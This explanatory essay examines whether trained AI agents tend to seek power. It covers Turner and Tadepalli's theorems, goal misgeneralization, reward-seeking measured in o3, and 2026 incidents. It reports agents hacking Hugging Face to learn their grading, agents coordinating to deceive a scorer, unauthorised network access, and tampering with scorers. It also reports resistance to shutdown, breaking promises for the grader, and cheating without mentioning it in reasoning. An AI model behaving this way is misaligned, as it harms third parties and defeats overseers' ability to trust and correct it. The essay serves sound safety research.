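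### Limits that Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge

Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove people will build AI systems that seek power against human interests. The results don't apply to systems whose decisions aren't retargetable, and some power-seeking may be welcome. For example, the owners of a mapping robot would want it to prevent its own deactivation.

The theory is also hard to apply to realistic environments. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states where the agent sees only part of its situation. A robot in the real world faces roughly this kind of environment, since it can't see what is happening in the next building. Even for Montezuma's Revenge, where Turner and Tadepalli could make strong simplifying assumptions, the proofs are several pages long. They hope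 further lemmas will make it easier to analyse situations that matter for real systems.

They also leave open what happens when training stops early. They conjecture that if a procedure would eventually settle on a decision rule that favours power-seeking for most rewards, then under mild conditions the same tendency appears after some finite amount of computation. But that amount could be enormous, as in Turner's example with a trillion actions, so the conjecture could be true even if no feasible training run were long enough for the tendency to appear.

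## From the reward function to the goals an agent learns

Turner and Tadepalli's theorems count reward functions, but a trained agent doesn't normally use its reward function to choose actions. In situations that training didn't cover, its behaviour depends on the habits or goals it learned. The argument therefore works only if different rewards produce correspondingly different goals. Turner and Tadepalli called this step speculation, and Turner has since criticised the most common version of it.

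### What reward does during training

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. It says that many people misunderstand this and so expect a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning to want reward itself. When someone eats pizza with friends, for example, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, perhaps that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly learns to value pizza and company rather than reward.

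Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because it has never been rewarded for planning to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

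Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. Turner argues that selecting agents for earning reward need not produce reward optimizers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but didn't produce people who care only about that.

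There are proofs that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. One of these, value iteration, repeatedly passes estimates of future reward back from each state to its neighbours. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration would eventually send the agent to get it. But Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore enough for these proofs to apply.

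Turner restricts the claim to algorithms such as PPO, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions and have no model of the environment. He says he hadn't yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. He also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since it could help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different algorithms. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is optimizing predicted reward by design, but a policy trained with PPO need not contain such a search.

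### Goals that follow the reward without being about it

Turner's objection weakens the retargeting argument less than it may seem to, because retargetability requires only that agents' behaviour change with the reward function they are trained on, not that they want reward. If designers reward one robot for binning rubbish and another for stacking plates, the first may come to pursue clean floors and the second tidy stacks. Neither goal is about reward, but swapping the rewards and retraining the robots would still swap their goals.

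The objection doesn't rule out power-seeking either, because an agent can seek power without seeking reward. A robot that pursues clean floors can clean more of them if it stays switched on. A footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thought an AI would probably want control over its reward button, if only to keep people from changing its values.

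Turner later applied the criticism to his own work. When he announced his 2022 paper with Tadepalli on the Alignment Forum in February 2023, he wrote that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target. He thought the newer paper made it less strongly, because it discusses utility functions and learned policies and he had edited it after noticing the problem. He still liked the theorems and considered them informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. But he thought focusing on optimal policies was misleading for alignment, and he worried that publicising the results would reinforce misguided ideas about utility maximization. He has since added disclaimers to the older paper.

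### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in the video game CoinRun, where an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its feedback during training was correct.

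If the designers had rewarded reaching the end of the level instead of the coin, the agent would have received the same rewards at the same moments. With the same random numbers, training would therefore have produced the same policy, as it does when two reward functions differ only in a reward the agent never reaches.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) predicts that whether a model learns a pattern of thought depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with and how strongly training selects for it through the behaviour it causes. In CoinRun, training selected equally for seeking the coin and for seeking the end of the level, so the network's initial tendencies must have determined which one it learned.

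Designers could still redirect the training process by varying the levels. If the coin were off the usual route in one level out of ten, an agent that always ran to the end would miss a tenth of the rewards, and training could correct it. But moving the coin after training doesn't redirect an agent that has learned to run to the end.

A process could pass the retargetability tests described earlier everywhere in its training environment and still produce agents whose goals in new situations don't depend on the reward in the way designers expect. The situations that worry people most, such as an agent's first real opportunity to avoid shutdown, are likely to be new.

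### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind argue in four steps that power-seeking is likely in new situations even if nobody can tell which goal the agent has learned.

1. They divide the possible states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are the best available. For CoinRun, this includes functions that reward the coin and functions that reward the end of the level.
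2. They assume that the agent learns a goal equivalent to one of these reward functions, and that training picks it at random, with every function in the set equally likely.
3. They place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown leads to a final state, whose reward the agent receives once. If it carries on, it can reach only states that it never visited in training.
4. Training puts no constraint on the rewards of these new states, so any of them can trade values and the result is still in the set. The permutations needed for Turner and Tadepalli's theorem are therefore available.

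The swaps that matter exchange the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Let r_off and r_s be these two rewards, neither of them negative, and let V be the number of times the agent can expect to visit the second state, with later visits counting for less. If V is greater than 1 and shutdown is the best choice, then

$$r_{\text{off}}\ \ge\ V\,r_s\ \ge\ r_s$$

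After the swap, the agent can get V × r_off by carrying on and only r_s by shutting down, so carrying on is now better unless every reward is zero. If there are n such states, each provides a different swap, so by the theorem at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on or are tied.

The discount rate γ determines how many states qualify. For example, an agent might be in an unfamiliar building with 100 rooms, where it can stay in any room as long as it likes but can't turn back on the way. One room is one step away, nine are ten steps away, and ninety are a hundred steps away. V for a room d steps away is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ).

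| Discount rate γ | V, 1 step away | V, 10 steps away | V, 100 steps away | Rooms that qualify | Minimum share that carry on or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.004 | almost 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.0003 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 37 | 100 | 99% |

A patient agent can benefit from rooms that an impatient one would hardly value, so shutdown has more competitors.

The result depends heavily on rewards being non-negative. If the agent loses between 1 and 10 points for every new state and γ is 0.99, it loses at most 10 points by shutting down, but almost 100 at the least by carrying on indefinitely. Shutdown is therefore better however those rewards are arranged. Designers do use negative rewards, as in the maze where the agent loses a point at every step, but nobody knows whether a learned goal would also penalise each step.

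### Does training choose a goal at random?

In an online exchange about the paper, Turner objected that the random draw is a poor model of how trained networks behave in new situations, because it assigns low probability to the results of actual experiments. Turner thought other ways of predicting generalisation did better.

Suppose a new CoinRun level has 1,000 places where an agent could stop, and the agent's goal assigns each a random value. The end of the level has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest value. Most agents with goals drawn this way would head for some arbitrary spot, but the real agent went to the end. Networks seem to carry over simple patterns from training, and a uniform draw over reward functions doesn't account for this.

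Krakovna agreed that the compatible set alone can't predict how a network will generalise, at least when none of the new states were in training. She claimed that the set can still predict power-seeking, since most of the goals in it favour power-seeking. Turner accepted this and said he had confused two questions. He agreed that power-seeking follows from the assumptions, but disagreed about whether they are likely to hold. He still thought power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons.

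Krakovna also argued that even the goals Turner expects, which relate to obvious correlates of past reward, would lead to some power-seeking, because gaining power correlates with many kinds of reward. This is plausible for an agent that wants to put away rubbish or finish levels. But the argument now depends on what those particular goals require, not on a count of all the goals compatible with training. It would be weaker for goals limited to the present task, because the agent might have little use for power afterwards.

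### Measuring whether models follow the grader

Language models provide a better test of whether reward itself can become a goal, because their pretraining data contain much about how AI systems are trained. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that some models act on what they believe is rewarded, and calls this reward-seeking. The paper calls the process that scores a model's output, such as a program that tests its code, the "grader". If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that serves the grader behaves identically to one that serves the developers.

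To separate the two, the researchers changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader and another authority had opposite preferences. For example, the documents might claim that the grader favours single quotation marks in Python code and users favour double ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy tends to write code the way it learned the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

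The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have worked less well, since a model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested. One model that recognised a test reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

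A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't complete its coding task without breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
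| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The results were similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the versions trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. It did less well on the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because that training had worked less well. The researchers also applied it to models that had learned to exploit flaws in their tests. On one coding choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5.

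In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but didn't find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show what causes the effect, but it is evidence against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking.

The results also don't quite show that o3 had become a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In most of these tests, the model chose between the grader's wishes and someone else's, not between reward and doing the task. Code works equally well with single or double quotation marks, for example, and a model that broke its promise still completed the task. One transcript that the researchers selected comes closer to showing reward optimization. The user asked for an odd number, other text in the prompt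 revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late version ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. In a later essay, Turner maintained that most "reward hacking" differs from what he had argued against, because the model finds an unintended solution to the task and doesn't pursue reward for its own sake.

A policy's behaviour can depend on what it believes about its reward, which matters for retargeting. The CoinRun agent kept going to the end of the level wherever the coin was, but the researchers redirected the late version of o3 after its reinforcement learning had ended by changing its beliefs about the grader. They did this with additional training on documents and no new rewards. To the extent that a model seeks reward, retargetability is a property of the finished policy as well as of the process that trained it.

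### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner's concession about broad training has become more relevant as companies train models on many more tasks. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments used to train agents at about a million. One model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. Spread evenly over a million environments, that would be only about a hundred attempts in each.

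With so few attempts per environment, a habit that works in only one of them has little chance to develop. But a strategy that helps in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards and then doing it, can be reinforced in all 100 million attempts.

*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a simple mathematical model. On each attempt, an agent either thinks about reward or relies on task-specific habits, and each approach has its own probability of success. Whichever earns more reward becomes more common, and the agent improves faster at an approach the more it uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a clear advantage or if the agent gets better at it quickly enough. Otherwise, task-specific habits become dominant.

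Adding environments changes the result because what the agent learns in one partly carries over to others. If reward-seeking is more successful on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills, enough different environments will make it dominant even if it was initially rare. In one set of simulations, each tenfold reduction in its initial probability multiplied the number of environments required by roughly the same factor (a power law).

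The model assumes, among other things, that learning ordinary task skills doesn't help an agent that thinks about reward, which the accompanying text calls unrealistic. A reader pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well to new tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of checking one's work or reading instructions carefully. Variety in training tasks favours general strategies, and seeking reward is only one of them.

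Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more formal account. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training methods.

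Varied training doesn't have to produce a single strategy, though. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives. The model may become a generalist, follow different policies in different environments, or keep changing strategy, depending on how easily it can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same circuits.

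### One general goal and the counting argument

The argument that a task-agnostic training process is dangerous assumes that different rewards produce different goals, and that most of these goals require power. The argument changes if varied training instead produces one general goal, such as doing whatever the grader rewards.

In the original example, the robot needs a master key to reach 12 of its 15 charging points, and each arrangement of rewards produces a robot that goes to one particular point. Suppose instead that varied training always produces the same robot, which finds out which point the grader rewards that day and goes there.

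If the robot learns the day's target before it leaves the room, it still takes the key for 12 of the 15 possible targets, or 80 per cent. The count now covers the targets a single robot might receive instead of the many robots that training might produce.

The count no longer applies on a day with no grader, because every arrangement of rewards used in training would have produced the same robot. It might stay at home, follow some old habit or go looking for a grader to please. Whether it takes the key depends on how its one goal extends to such a day, and all robots trained this way would probably do the same thing. For a company that runs thousands of copies, this could be better or worse than having 80 per cent of them take the key, but the theorem doesn't show which.

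The case for power-seeking is stronger if the robot has to decide about the key before it learns the target. Taking the key raises its chance of being able to reach the rewarded point from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, so it should take the key every day, even when the target turns out to be in its own room. Power in the formal sense is almost exactly what an agent should maximize when it doesn't yet know which reward function will apply. So a single goal of satisfying future graders could make power more useful than most specific goals would.

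This reasoning applies only to an agent that cares about tasks it hasn't yet received. Developers usually give a language model its task at the start and reward it for that task alone, so it has no particular reason to prepare for the next one. An agent whose rewards depend on a series of tasks over many months would have a reason to prepare.

Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to themselves. They can't tell the two apart from their measurements, because both kinds of model do what they believe is rewarded. In the second kind, many different goals could produce the same rewarded behaviour, so designers couldn't select among them by changing the reward. Those goals might be as varied as Krakovna and Kramár assume in their random draw, but any tendency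 to seek power would come from the goals, not from the retargetability of the training process.

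## What trained agents have been found to do

If Turner and Tadepalli's argument is right, agents should seek power more often as training methods become more capable, and should do so under many different rewards. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in small simulations, text games and language models. Some results fit the prediction, but no experiment so far has tested both parts of it together.

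### What would count as evidence

A good test could use the robot that needs a master key to reach 12 of its 15 charging points. Researchers could train robots to reach each of the 15 points and save copies at several stages of training. The prediction is that few of the early copies take the key, whatever their target, and that about 80 per cent of the late ones do. If the early copies took it just as often, better training would not explain why the late ones take it.

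For a language model, the "key" might be a password, extra computing power or control over its own off switch. Two kinds of behaviour could be mistaken for evidence. If a prompt instructs the model to succeed at all costs and mentions an unguarded password, a model that takes the password may only be following the prompt's suggestion. A model may also be copying the many stories in its pretraining data about machines that refuse to be switched off. An agent trained from scratch in a game has read no such stories, so its behaviour is easier to interpret, but the game is much simpler than the real world.

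### Power in small grid worlds

In 2022, researchers used Turner's definition to calculate power directly in small simulated grid worlds. They gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1, found the best policy, repeated this for many sets of rewards and averaged the results.

In a three-by-three grid, an agent in the centre has five options (moving in four directions or staying put), while one in the corner has three. If the agent cares almost entirely about its next step, the formula given earlier for k options gives it a power of about 5/6 in the centre and 3/4 in the corner. In a maze, short-sighted agents had about equal power at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. For far-sighted agents, power was concentrated at a few junctions near the middle.

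This agrees with common sense about which positions are good, but the differences are small for patient agents. With a discount rate of 0.99, the earlier limit on reversible moves implies that the centre of the small grid is worth at most 0.02 more than the corner.

The researchers then put two agents in the same world, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. Even when the agents' final goals did not conflict, on average they competed over intermediate positions. This helps connect power over outcomes to power over people, at least in the settings they examined.

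The number of options an agent has can still be a misleading measure of its power when other agents respond to its choices. Suppose a car's owner would accept any price above $5,000, and a buyer makes a binding public promise never to pay more than $5,001. The buyer now has fewer options but a stronger bargaining position, because the owner can't get more than $5,001 from the buyer and would accept that price.

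All of these agents followed optimal policies for random rewards, so the simulations show what the definition of power implies but not whether training finds such policies.

### Text adventures with rewards

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) tests agents in text-based games. In each game, the agent reads a story, chooses from a menu of actions and receives a reward when it achieves one of the story's goals. Pan and colleagues compared agents trained on these rewards with agents that chose actions at random, and also tested language models.

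According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark measures power using labels on each scene that record changes in physical energy, money, the well-being of others and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of these changes over a whole playthrough, averaged across several playthroughs.

According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically. If random agents stand in for weak training, these results point in the direction the argument predicts. But the benchmark's measure of unethical behaviour includes harm to others and thirteen kinds of ethical violation as well as power-seeking.

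The power score also differs from Turner's definition of power. A character who escapes from a locked cell can do far more, but may gain no money, energy or status and so score nothing. Because the score is a total, an agent that keeps a story going for 40 scenes scores four times as high as one that gains power at the same rate for ten.

A bigger difficulty is that people wrote the stories and chose the goals. In a story about a struggle for a throne, the author is likely to reward taking the throne. An agent that seizes power there has learned what it was rewarded for, so instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain its behavior. The 30 games in the test set have 30 different reward functions, but all come from authors who wanted an exciting plot.

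Researchers could deal with this by reassigning the points within each game and training new agents. Suppose two of a game's ten achievements involve ruling the kingdom. If the new agents still acquired money and allies when the points went to planting a garden or finding a lost brother, the agents would be seeking power as a means to those goals. This experiment would test the prediction much more directly than the original rewards do.

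He et al. (2025) asked whether language models trained mainly by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more than models trained on human preferences. Their question is closer to Turner and Tadepalli's subject, but any difference between the groups is hard to interpret. Training on human preferences is usually reinforcement learning too, with a reward based on what human raters like, and raters tend to dislike answers about taking control. A difference might therefore reflect only the different rewards. To find out whether more training causes more power-seeking, researchers would have to test one model at several points in its training while keeping the reward fixed.

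### Shutdown and self-preservation

Developers and outside evaluators now test whether language models try to preserve themselves or acquire resources. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, places models in escape scenarios and checks whether they try to spread to more resources or ensure their own survival. It also covers agents that expand their own memory and tools as they work.

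An escape scenario gives a model both a danger and a way out, so it is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it tends to do. If a model copies itself in such a scenario, it is capable of that step, but the argument from retargetability depends on whether it would look for such a step during ordinary work.

In the best-known tests, a model typically learns partway through a task that someone is about to switch it off, and researchers record whether it interferes. Some models have interfered, which looks like the standard example of instrumental convergence, since a model can't finish its task if it is off.

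The main objection is that the instructions are often ambiguous. The model is told to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and it can't do both. If nobody has said which matters more, a model that keeps working may have misinterpreted what people wanted. Researchers can test this by stating clearly that shutdown takes priority. If the interference then stops, ambiguity is probably the explanation, and otherwise they need another one.

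A second check would help to separate instrumental reasoning from imitation. Researchers could announce the shutdown after the task is finished. Resisting would then no longer serve the task, but a model imitating stories about machines afraid of being switched off might well resist anyway.

Even without ambiguity, one task would not be enough to test the theorems, which are about a majority of reward settings. The same test would have to cover many tasks, including some that the model could finish just as well after being switched off and on again.

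### Unauthorised access to real systems

In several incidents in 2026, language models gained access that nobody had granted them during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data called a flag.

In one series of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

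Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four further incidents in tests built by another evaluation partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

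Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to seek power, so four in 481 million does not measure how often a model seeks power when it can. The first scan would also have missed a model that gained some other kind of power without using the internet.

OpenAI agents caused the most prominent incident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that hundreds of them reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

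These incidents are the closest thing to real-world evidence for the prediction. Access to another computer lets an agent do more things, so it is power in the technical sense, and the agents apparently sought it as a means to something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". That willingness to do harm is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described.

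However, in all of these tasks the model was told to break into computers. A model that attacks the wrong computer has gone beyond its instructions, but the instructions had already suggested the method. In the four incidents with the faulty set-up, the models had also been told that nothing they attacked was real. The tasks also had very similar rewards, whereas the prediction is about many different rewards. The same behaviour in an agent that was booking flights or proving theorems would be much stronger evidence. The search for a grader's rules is also consistent with the reward-seeking found in the experiments with o3. If that explains it, the power would serve one general goal.

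The incidents also don't show that more capable models are more inclined to overstep. Evaluators give these models harder tests, more tools and more time, so the number of incidents could rise with capability even if every model were equally inclined to overstep.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two others are that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did.

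METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though only as a best guess, and they credited limited capabilities more than safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

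METR's account resembles the explanation that Turner and Tadepalli gave in 2022 for the good behaviour of agents at the time. In their explanation, an agent whose training never discovered how to resist shutdown has no tendency to resist, so the danger appears when training finds a new kind of behaviour. METR's account instead allows that a model might have a dangerous tendency but be unable to do catastrophic damage without being caught. The behaviour may then already be present on a small scale, and the danger grows as the model becomes better at it.

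The 2026 incidents fit the second account better. The models easily discovered that they could attack an outside system, whereas DQN almost never found the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. But people found out about the attacks, and the damage was limited.

On either account, the reassurance may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

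Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to take this seriously, since an agent's behaviour can change quickly once it finds a reward in training, as happened in the five-cell corridor. If power-seeking developed in the same way, tests run shortly before the change would show very little of it.

### Cheating does not simply rise with capability

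Results from tests of cheating are more encouraging. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, each variant runs five times, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

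| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheated least. The newer models from Anthropic and Google also cheated less than the older ones in the table. The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but that is still well below the rate for Claude Opus 5, and the differences at the bottom of the table are far too large to be noise.

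Cheating isn't the same as power-seeking, though. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. This harmed the other team but gave the agent no new abilities. An agent could also seek power without cheating, for example by asking for more computing time than it needs.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability either. An automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how much a model cheats.

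In one case, a set-up error made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This is closer to power-seeking than most cheating, because the model was trying to gain access to a system it could then use.

Results from two OpenAI models support AISI's conclusion about training. The news site Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was more capable, but OpenAI found that it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning.

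If that is right, the result supports Turner and Tadepalli's claim that training can be redirected, since the behaviour changed when developers changed the rewards, among other things. It also counts against a simple reading of their argument, on which more capable training automatically produces more of the unwanted behaviour. It did not do so here, because the developers were trying to reduce that behaviour. The theorems are based on a count of all the ways of arranging the rewards, but a developer who notices a problem can look for an arrangement that avoids it.

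A lower rate of cheating doesn't always mean less harm. If an operator runs a million tasks a day, a model that cheats on 0.8 per cent of them still cheats 8,000 times a day. As AISI points out, a more capable model may also cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. METR's concern about growing capabilities is therefore compatible with Gray Swan's low rates.

### What a low score could mean

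A model might score well because it has learned to respect limits, or because it has learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra warns that the second possibility, called evaluation awareness, restricts what its alignment tests can show. Turner's warning about policies that "play dumb" also applies here.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught the models to do well on those benchmarks in particular.

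Neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning solves the problem. In AISI's experiments, models that had attempted to cheat described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them directly, but a model can still notice that a situation looks like a safety test. OpenAI's simulation is based on tasks from the company's own work, which should be harder to tell from real use. Researchers studying power-seeking could likewise use ordinary tasks of many kinds, leave some unneeded access within reach, and compare copies of one model saved at different stages of its training.
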